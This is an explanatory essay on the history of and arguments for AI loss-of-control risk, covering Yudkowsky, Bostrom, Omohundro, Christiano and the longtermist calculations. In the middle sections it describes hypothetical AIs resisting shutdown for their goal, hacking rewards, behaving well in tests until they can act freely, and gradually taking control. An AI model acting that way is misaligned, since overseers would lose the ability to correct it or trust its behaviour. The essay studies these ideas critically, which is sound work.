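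Yudkowsky now pictured a machine with a model that predicts the results of possible actions and a utility function, a rule that scores those results. The machine takes whichever action leads to the highest score. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer towards a different future. People who think of a machine as a mind with goals naturally wonder whether it might come to see that its goals are foolish, but no step in this process checks whether the scores are morally right. A philosopher who believes that reason itself can move people to act well might reply that Yudkowsky had left this kind of reason out of his definition. Yudkowsky had at least described a powerful machine that could work without it.

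He then looked back at his 1997 design and decided that it would have killed everyone. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have filled its part of the universe with general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he knew he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. This was hard because people in his field gave status to those who had code or at least a start-up. He had also been telling people that if a careful project slowed down, careless ones would overtake it. Looking back, he thought this argument had persuaded him because losing a race felt real to him and killing everyone by mistake did not.

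Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made much the same objection in the comments. He thought that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably lose. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the plan leads to a good outcome. This seems right about a single project, but neither this answer nor Yudkowsky's change of mind removed the risk that someone else would get there first with a worse plan.

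The institute's change of purpose is harder to date. According to the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute was founded to accelerate AI and has focused on the risks since 2005. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

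### How far to trust his account

Much of this story relies on Yudkowsky's recollections from 2008. He warned readers that he could not stand to reread his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final change to 2003.

Documents from the time support the outline of Yudkowsky's account. The 1996 post shows that he wanted speed before he gave nanotechnology as the reason, which he did in the 1999 plan. *Creating Friendly AI* shows him halfway between his old view and his later one. He had the crucial idea by May 2004, when he wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for what he wanted to build. Only he can vouch for the thought about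 Atkins or the unfinished story.

The posts make him look foolish, which is a reason to believe them. But they also show him escaping an error that rival AI designers were still making, which suited the case he was arguing in 2008.

### Bostrom's quieter route

Bostrom's papers do not show a shift from wanting superintelligence to fearing it. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and published "How Long Before Superintelligence?", which was about timing rather than safety. He compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

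Bostrom was still a transhumanist four years later, when he published his classification of existential risks. Besides sudden extinction, which he called a "bang", he included the "crunch", in which people survive but never develop into something more than human. So if a world government permanently stopped technological progress, he would have counted that as an existential disaster too.

In his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As Burden and colleagues explain, it could make more of them by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it would have a reason to stop its overseers from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. In 1997, Yudkowsky would have expected such a machine to realise that paperclips were pointless,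 but Bostrom's machine could be brilliant at everything else and never have a reason to change its goal.

In the same paper that introduced the best-known example of AI catastrophe, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible. He thought this would minimize the total risk, since superintelligence could then protect people from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom discussed what would be lost through delay in another 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste".

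### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence and that people would merge with them. Joy found the forecast believable and frightening.

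In April 2000 Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might be able to copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up research into technologies that were too dangerous.

Kurzweil accepted that these technologies were dangerous but thought that people could manage them. Burden and colleagues quote him predicting that strong AI would mean "a creation of biology has finally mastered its own intelligence". He expected 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He had less reason to fear the new intelligence as a rival because he thought people would become part of it.

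Joy and Kurzweil largely agreed about what computers would be able to do but disagreed about whether people would still be in charge afterwards. Neither the trend in computer hardware nor any experiment of the time could settle that question.

Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment in *Creating Friendly AI*. He objected to Joy's use of "we" because humanity had never shown the unity that a worldwide ban would need. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He suggested that supporters of a ban try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. Unless every country complied, computers would keep improving until states that ignored the ban could build AI, then smaller groups, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement.

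This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against delay. Yudkowsky considered that a ban might postpone AI by a few years, and objected that whoever broke the ban would then build it first. But people could also use the extra years to learn how to make AI safe. In 2001 he had little reason to value that time, because he thought safety would add so little to the work, but a year later he decided that he needed more time himself.

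### Enthusiasts first

Several founders of the concern had been so enthusiastic about technology that a general fear of it can't easily explain their views. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky describes reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technological progress, at the age of nine. He grew up suspicious of anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits, and associated such people with the opponents of smallpox vaccination. After 2002 he still wanted to build a superintelligence, as did Bostrom. Joy had spent his career making computers.

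Their enthusiasm also meant that they already believed a superintelligence was coming and could become immensely powerful very quickly, which most outsiders doubted. Yudkowsky still believed this after he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do. In doing so he gave up his plans and lost some status, but this shows only that he was sincere. He had been just as sincere in 1997, when he made an elaborate argument for the opposite conclusion. A reader of the 2008 posts reasonably asked how much his "gross past failures" had reduced his confidence in his current thinking.

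The example of the astronomer Martin Rees shows how much concern about catastrophic AI risk depended on belief in superintelligence. In 2003 he published *Our Final Century*, a book about the ways humanity might destroy itself. But Burden and colleagues report that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

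## What argument persuaded them that control could be lost?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the fullest early statement of the case for loss of control. Unlike Kurzweil's prediction, this case doesn't rest on a forecast date. Bostrom doesn't present it as a numbered argument, and a critic complained in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* that he often leaves his conclusion implicit. Readers have reconstructed the reasoning in different ways. The table below uses five premises that appear in most versions and a sixth, about competition, that people often forget. Each conclusion also depends on the premises in the rows above it.

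| Conclusion | What it adds to the premises |
|---|---|
| A brilliant machine could have a terrible goal | Superintelligence is possible, and intelligence does not fix goals |
| That machine would resist correction | Most goals reward self-preservation and resources |
| People would probably build such a machine | Human values are hard to specify |
| People could not repair the mistake in time | Superintelligence may arrive faster than people can react |
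| One machine could overpower everyone else | One project pulls far ahead of its rivals |

Someone who rejects the premise about speed can therefore still expect people to lose control, though probably with more warning. Everything in the table also depends on the machine being an agent, which chooses actions to reach a goal. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky objected in 2012 that people could build AI as a tool instead.

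### How much smarter, and how soon

The argument that superintelligence is possible rests mostly on physics. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom's observation that transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and that light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. AI scientists no cleverer than human ones, but a million times faster, could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

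Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that squirrels are much faster than turtles but do not rule over them, and that running faster only saves time. MIRI replied that saving time is what makes the machine dangerous, because it could gain thousands of years of experience before people responded. MIRI also conceded that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the machine would have to wait for someone to build it. This seems to seriously limit what speed can do, though some important work, such as writing better software, needs much less building.

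Bostrom described the speed of improvement with a simple relation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. *O* is optimisation power, the effort that people or the machine itself put into improving it, and *R* is recalcitrance, how hard the machine is to improve. The relation is nearly a definition, so any forecast made with it depends on how *O* and *R* change as the machine gets smarter.

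Suppose a machine starts at *I* = 1 and does all the work of improving itself. Its effort is proportional to its intelligence, with a coefficient of 0.1 a year, so dI/dt = 0.1 × I / R.

- If recalcitrance stays at 1, then dI/dt = 0.1 × I, and growth is exponential: I = e^(0.1t), where *t* is the time in years.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine's extra ability only just keeps up with the extra difficulty. Then dI/dt = 0.1, and I = 1 + 0.1t.
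- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, each gain makes the next one easier. Then dI/dt = 0.1 × I², and I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t), which grows without limit as *t* approaches ten.

| Years | Recalcitrance rises | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no limit |

The dispute over the intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is real. After two years the three machines are almost level, so an early observer would have trouble telling which case they were seeing.

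Bostrom thought that around the human level, making a machine more intelligent would probably stay about as hard or get easier. It could get easier if a project found one last missing insight when everything else was ready, bought far more hardware, or let its machine read the whole internet. He also expected effort to rise, first because success would attract money and then because the machine would start to contribute to the work. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

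Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, broke this chapter's argument into ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* and said she did not think it held. To test whether more effort speeds up progress, she looked at renewable energy, where government funding had jumped around 1980. Measures of technical progress responded surprisingly little, and some were almost straight lines. One commenter asked why a human-level machine would still have the internet left to read, since its makers would presumably have already used such an easy source of improvement, as the developers of language models later did.

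Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that recalcitrance is likely to be high. He treated prediction as a basic part of intelligence and listed four ways to improve it: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, better starting assumptions and better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and hardware limits speed. A machine can't improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, and it has to get new data from the world. This shows that self-improvement must end somewhere, as Bostrom had also said when he wrote that growth would stop near physical limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are anywhere near human ability. Benthall's point about data is stronger, because it gives a reason for growth to slow down long before it reaches physical limits. He was wrong to say that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom discusses diminishing returns in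 the same chapter for several ways of raising intelligence, including better diet and drugs.

Another problem is that *I* has no agreed unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a quantity that grows exponentially grows in a straight line when measured by its logarithm. So the first two columns of the table could describe the same machine measured in two ways. Taking logarithms would not remove the unlimited growth in the last column, but other changes of measure can. For example, a machine's average time between errors becomes infinite when it stops making errors, but that doesn't make it infinitely intelligent.

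The same paper finds a further obstacle to unlimited growth. An AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each version, and only finitely many rounds fit into a year unless they keep getting shorter. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. Real rounds almost certainly have a minimum length. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and AI that sped up research only tenfold would bring a decade of progress every year. Ruling out infinite growth doesn't refute the argument that control could be lost, because that argument depends only on progress outrunning the people who are supposed to supervise it.

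### The chess robot

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked a conference in Memphis to consider a robot whose only goal was to play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that a sufficiently powerful version would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless it was designed very carefully.

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off. Stopping the owner would take as long as ten games. Resisting is then worth 990 wins and complying is worth none, so a robot that picks the action with the highest score will resist. It has no fear of death or dislike of its owner. Omohundro derived other "drives" in the same way:

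- The robot has a reason to improve its own software, because a better player will win more games for the rest of its existence.
- It has a reason to protect its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the case of someone who tries to make it value checkers as well. It would resist, because it would then play less chess.
- It has a reason to acquire computers, energy and matter, since it could use them to play more or better chess, and its goal contains nothing about the people who own them.

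Omohundro expected audiences to accept this argument and start thinking about safe designs. Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that some people instead stood up red in the face to argue with him, although his nine-year-old nephew had understood the point easily.

One obvious fix is to give the robot points for allowing its owner to switch it off. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others at MIRI on why this is hard. If the robot gets 500 points for being off, it still prefers to resist. If it gets 1,500, it has a reason to make its owner press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. If its designers make the two outcomes worth the same, it can try risky strategies and force a shutdown whenever they go badly. Researchers call a system corrigible if people can easily correct it, and this robot isn't corrigible at any of these settings.

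Omohundro also had to explain why real machines would behave like this idealised robot. He cited an economic theorem that roughly implies an agent must act as if it were maximising a score to avoid being exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can spend all their money travelling between them and never end up better off. He expected self-improving machines to notice such weaknesses and remove them. Bostrom was more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit it loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and becoming consistent takes effort. Burden and colleagues note that humans don't maximise a single score either, so general intelligence evidently doesn't require it.

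In the same paper, Bostrom stated the two claims that later writers usually cite. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His argument did not rely on the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Even if a fully rational being would have to care about morality, he argued, a machine could be extremely good at planning without being rational in that sense. For example, the chess robot could read every book on ethics, use them to predict its owner's behavior, and go on playing chess.

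Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these goals is close to Omohundro's, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person might resist. He noted that nobody would say people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reasons to file one.

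Popular versions of Bostrom's argument usually leave out his qualifications. A chess robot that could copy itself might have little reason to protect any one body. It might also have little reason to become more intelligent if it had a reliable adviser, and trying to seize resources from equally strong rivals might be a mistake. A machine has the strongest reason to acquire resources without limit when it has no serious rivals and can expand easily. A modest goal would not necessarily restrain such a machine. After making the 32 paperclips it was asked for, it could use spare resources to keep checking them, because each check would slightly raise the chance that it had succeeded.

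### Why not give it better goals?

A machine that will pursue whatever goal it has needs a good one, which can be hard to specify. The chess robot could engage in the kind of reward hacking that McCarthy had foreseen in 1972. If its designer tells it to maximize its counter of games won, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. That is easier for chess, which has exact rules, than for a goal such as curing cancer, which a machine might pursue by experimenting on people against their will.

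Adding exceptions one at a time is unlikely to work, because designers would have to think of every disastrous shortcut before the machine found it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. He meant it as a direction for research rather than a design. Burden and colleagues ask how much people would have to agree before the machine could act.

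Davis thought the problem was much easier. He argued that an AI that was good at manipulating people would need to understand their morality, and that it was hard to see why getting such an AI to follow morality should be difficult. MIRI answered that understanding a motive doesn't mean adopting it. It also argued that researchers can easily see whether a program is getting better at recognising pictures, but people disagree about ethics, and a machine that gets ethics wrong doesn't necessarily become less capable. Even so, a machine that already understands what people value must be easier to instruct than one that doesn't, so Davis's argument removed part of the difficulty.

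### Could one project pull far ahead?

Even if AI improves quickly, it might do so everywhere, with thousands of firms and governments keeping one another in check. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on Overcoming Bias. MIRI later collected their posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

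Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team used its own tools to make better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the team never became extraordinarily productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

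Engelbart had the key ideas, so Hanson did not attribute the failure to a missing insight. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team that keeps its work secret loses that community's help, but if it shares the work, rivals can copy it. This was Hanson's best reason for doubting that one AI project could overtake the world. He also noted that farming and industry had spread without the first farmers or factory owners displacing everyone else, mainly, he thought, because information leaked between competitors.

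Yudkowsky's best reason was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse made an engineer's job a little easier but left the engineer's brain as it was. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own designer, so an early lead might keep growing. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

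Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* gives an example where this effect is small. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save only 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes very slightly sooner. Growth becomes explosive only near what Bostrom called the crossover, where the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. The question is whether one project can reach the crossover while the rest of the world is still far behind.

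Hanson had the better evidence about how inventions usually spread, but all of it came from cases where people did the inventing. Yudkowsky had found a real difference between an AI and Engelbart's mouse, but he hadn't shown that it was large enough to support his conclusion. Neither persuaded the other. They debated the question again in person in 2011, and Hanson was still attacking the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In an extract posted by Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson says he doubts that a tiny team will find a single big innovation in AI software. A critic can reject that scenario and still accept the broader claim that AI will speed up AI research.

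### Possible goals and likely goals

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who took the risk seriously. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, said in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he thought the classic arguments relied too much on a sudden jump from fairly limited AI to superintelligence. He also objected to treating the range of possible goals as a guide to the likely ones. Most conceivable goals might lead a superintelligent machine to do something terrible, but engineers do not choose goals at random, and they train and test a system's abilities and behaviour together. For example, a cleaning robot that threw away its owner's passport would fail as a product long before anyone made it superintelligent.

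This is a good objection to arguments that treat orthogonality as a forecast. Bostrom himself wrote in a footnote that the thesis was about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and did not show how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. He also had a partial reply. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might help people because that was the best way to get more computers, then change its behaviour at once when it was strong enough to do better without them. So good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that the goal is good. This reply works only if the machine already has a long-range goal and understands its situation well enough to wait, which is part of what Garfinkel wanted defenders of the argument to show.

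Grace returned to the subject in October 2022 with a long list of counterarguments to what she called the basic case. She questioned whether advanced AI would be goal-directed in the strong sense the argument needs, since a system can be useful while pursuing aims loosely and inconsistently. She doubted that a machine's values had to match human ones exactly for the future to go well, noting that image generators had learned to produce convincing human faces from examples even though nobody can write down a definition of a face. She also thought the argument would apply to corporations, which pursue goals, can do things no individual can do, and do not share all of humanity's values, yet have not destroyed humanity.

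The example of faces weakens the claim that people must specify everything they value in advance. But it doesn't show that a machine will act on the values it has learned, since a machine could understand ethics without being motivated to follow it. The example of corporations is harder for defenders of the argument to answer. They can reply that corporations consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse orders or report crimes, while an AI could be much faster and copy itself. But this reply depends on the machine having a very large advantage, so anyone who makes it must also defend the premises about speed and superiority.

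*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis, presents the case for loss of control much as it stood in 2014. People specify the wrong goal, the machine adopts useful intermediate goals, its intelligence explodes, it resists correction, and it is too clever for anyone to stop. Swoboda and colleagues then test three objections that are common in the press. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk causes hype and investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. Even if talk of extinction does distract from present harms, that would not make loss of control less likely, because the objection is about where attention should go.

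Another objection is that there would be checkpoints, moments when people could intervene before a disaster. Unlike the complaint about distraction, this objection directly challenges the case. The original argument included two answers to it. The machine might improve too quickly for people to use the checkpoints, or it might behave well enough to pass them.

### Failure without a sudden takeoff

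In his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like", Paul Christiano, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, described two ways people could lose control without a powerful AI surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage. He thought that familiar story was probably wrong.

In one scenario, machines become very good at achieving whatever people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safe, and easier to raise a company's recorded profits than to make it useful. At first the measures roughly track what people care about, and life improves. As the systems become more powerful, they find more ways to raise the numbers without improving what the numbers were meant to measure. Some people notice, but the systems are doing most of the work and understand it better than their supervisors do. Humanity gradually loses control,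 and there is no clear moment when it should have rebelled.

Christiano's other route keeps more of Omohundro's reasoning. Training rewards behaviour that looks good, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to look good, so training might produce such systems by accident. They could behave well for years while people put them in charge of more of the economy. A war or other shock might then cause many of them to fail at once, and people would no longer be able to run things without them.

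In the table's terms, Christiano dropped the sudden arrival of superintelligence and the single project that pulls far ahead. He kept the difficulty of specifying values, and his second route also keeps the incentive to gain influence. In his account, people don't fix the problem because of competition rather than speed, since a firm or country that refused to rely on AI would fall behind those that relied on it. His account could therefore work with any of the three growth curves, including the straight line.

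If AI progress is gradual, people also have more chances to prevent the disaster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that there would be time to test machines slightly less capable than people and to involve governments, although no one would control the overall result. Christiano therefore has to explain why people would fail to use years of warning. Competition is a plausible explanation, but societies have sometimes restrained profitable technologies, so it makes the failure he describes possible rather than inevitable.

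## Did the concern depend on caring about the far future?

People can worry about losing control of AI without caring about future generations, because a machine that might kill everyone alive today seems worth worrying about anyway. But many of those who spread the concern after 2000 also held some version of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one. Critics often attack the two together, as if the concern about AI depended on longtermism.

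### From Parfit to strong longtermism

The philosophy is much older than the word "longtermism", which came into use around 2017. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse because the first war already kills nearly everyone. The Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation was only a few thousand years old, so the survivors could still have almost all of human history ahead of them.

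In *The End of the World* (1996), a book about extinction, the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity perhaps a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries. He argued against philosophers who see no loss when possible people never get to live. That disagreement continues, and GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) also mentions a practical objection from economists such as William Nordhaus, that if future generations counted for that much, people today would have to save and invest far more than they are willing to.

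Bostrom quantified the idea in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that the galaxies near our own could support so many people that about 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling them. He still concluded that safety mattered much more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

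In a 2013 paper he used a lower figure of 10^16 future lives, which assumes that the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years and that each lives for a century. The same year, Nick Beckstead finished a doctoral thesis at Rutgers on the "overwhelming importance" of shaping the far future, which included lasting changes for better or worse as well as extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later wrote the standard statement of the strong version, "The Case for Strong Longtermism", first circulated in 2019. They argued that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future.

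### What the numbers decide

In these claims, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by Δp saves *N* × Δp lives in expectation, where *N* is the number of lives that would be lost to extinction. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, a cut of one millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) saves 100 million lives in expectation. If only the roughly 8 billion people now living count, a cut of one percentage point saves 80 million.

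The table also includes a middle case. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed that humanity had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year. At that rate, civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average, which comes to 10^11 lives at ten billion lives a century.

| Cut in extinction risk | Only people now alive | A future of about 1,000 years | Bostrom's 10^16 lives |
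|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 1 billion | 100 trillion |
| A thousandth of a point | 80,000 | 1 million | 100 billion |
| A millionth of a point | 80 | 1,000 | 100 million |

Someone who ignores the future entirely would still count a one-percentage-point cut in the risk among the best things anyone has ever done. A cut of a millionth of a point saves 80 living people, which is well worth doing if it is cheap, but only the future lives in the right-hand column could make it a priority for the world.

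Greaves and MacAskill's own example falls in the middle row. They supposed that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is equivalent to saving 80,000 living people at $12,500 each. They put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $4,000, so on their figures a donor who cares only about the living should buy nets. But they had deliberately chosen cautious figures, with a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and spending that removes a hundredth of it. If the chance is 10 per cent and the spending still removes a hundredth of it, the same money is equivalent to saving 8 million living people at $125 each, and the same donor should fund AI safety instead.

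One person's contribution may be tiny even if the danger is large. A career with a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction saves 800 living people in expectation, more than most doctors can expect to save. At one in ten billion, it saves less than one, so the case for choosing that career has to rest on the benefit to future people.

Even when the risk is high, the far future matters a great deal to one question, which is how long to delay superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, someone who counts only living people should accept a delay of at most about 16 months to cut the risk by one percentage point, because a longer delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Bostrom's utilitarian, who also counts future people, would wait ten million years for the same reduction. Bostrom saw in 2003 that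 people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry.

### Are there really that many lives at stake?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the right-hand column is badly inflated. In his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argues that advocates have overstated the value of reducing existential risk in several ways. One is that they overlook later risks, since people who survive this century still have to survive the centuries after it.

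Suppose the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *r*, so the expected gain is *r* × 1/*r*, or one century of human life, whatever *r* is. This result is awkward for anyone who believes both that the world is very dangerous and that the future is astronomically valuable, because humanity can't expect to last long if the danger persists.

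The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger will fall. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Bostrom's institute, gave GiveWell reasons to expect this in 2013. Humanity may eventually run out of surprising new technologies, violence has declined over history, settlements in space would be hard to destroy all at once, and better surveillance could stop people who want to cause a disaster. He expected a civilisation descended from ours to exist in a million years. Any one of these trends could fail, but a longtermist doesn't need to be sure of them, because a 10 per cent chance of 10^16 lives is still an expected 10^15 lives. Thorstad's argument works well against people who simply assume a long future but less well against those who give reasons to expect one, and it doesn't change the figures in the column for people now alive.

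### Pascal's mugging

If *N* is large enough, the multiplication can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky published a story about this problem on 19 October 2007, according to the reference entry *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely it is that he has this power, he can always name a number big enough to make paying seem worthwhile. The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is a good enough reason to believe in God.

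Critics compared MIRI's appeals to donors to Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which a mugger demands money by threatening an enormous but very improbable harm. Yudkowsky objected that he had invented it as a puzzle about reasoning, not as advice. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that people who plan their lives around a jackpot with odds of 1 in 10,000 are "almost certainly doomed in practice". He then recounted how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions. Fermi called them a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

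Yudkowsky thought AI was this kind of risk. He became so tired of the comparison with Pascal's Wager that in one comment he typed the same sentence three times in capitals: "Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs".

He also worried about the opposite mistake. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) he imagined someone who gives claims about enormous stakes such a low probability that no evidence could change their mind. He tentatively proposed lowering a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people it would put in your power, since very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many. He thought this made little difference to real existential risks.

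Beckstead was more willing to accept the uncomfortable conclusion. He admitted that people who follow his argument must be content with a very small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. In practice, he recommended a mixed strategy, which he defended only as the best option for people who don't yet know how to reason about long shots.

Two later essays by other writers make Yudkowsky's point about AI more calmly. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is an ordinary one, though it also criticises people who say the future is so vast that the probability hardly matters. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* expresses doubt that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, but points out that people who work on the problem give figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and never one in a sextillion. Those figures might be far too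 high, but correcting them would require evidence about AI rather than a different moral theory.

### What Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about

On 16 January 2014 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, met Holden Karnofsky to find out why he didn't share their priorities. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which was then best known for recommending charities that fight malaria and parasitic worms. The edited transcript they published (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014) is some of the best evidence of how much the concern about AI depended on caring about the far future.

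Karnofsky began by rejecting MIRI's vocabulary. He was interested in "global catastrophic risks" and thought that drawing a sharp line between these and existential risks was "too much precision". A disaster that left survivors might lead to a world war. It might also end the rapid growth that began with the Industrial Revolution, which nobody fully understands and which might never restart. On this view Parfit's two wars differ less than they seem to, because a war that kills 99 per cent of people could also destroy humanity's future. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the participants spent much of the first nine pages talking past each other. Karnofsky had taken "existential risk" to mean something that kills everybody more or less at once, while the others were using Bostrom's broader definition.

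Karnofsky also doubted the calculations. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, the dirt being present suffering. He wanted very much to clean it off, but he wasn't sure that a painting a billion times larger would be a billion times better. Yudkowsky found it obvious that most of the value would lie beyond Earth, just as most of your meals don't come from any one restaurant.

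Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about the far future. But Yudkowsky asked what GiveWell would do differently if Karnofsky fully accepted the far-future standard. Karnofsky thought that accepting it five years earlier would have changed little. By 2014 it would have made him lean somewhat more towards extreme AI scenarios, though he still didn't expect "a huge change".

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky differed much more about AI itself. Karnofsky thought that AGI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". Yudkowsky called the danger a "mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability, rather than a tail risk". When Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of AI might explain the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

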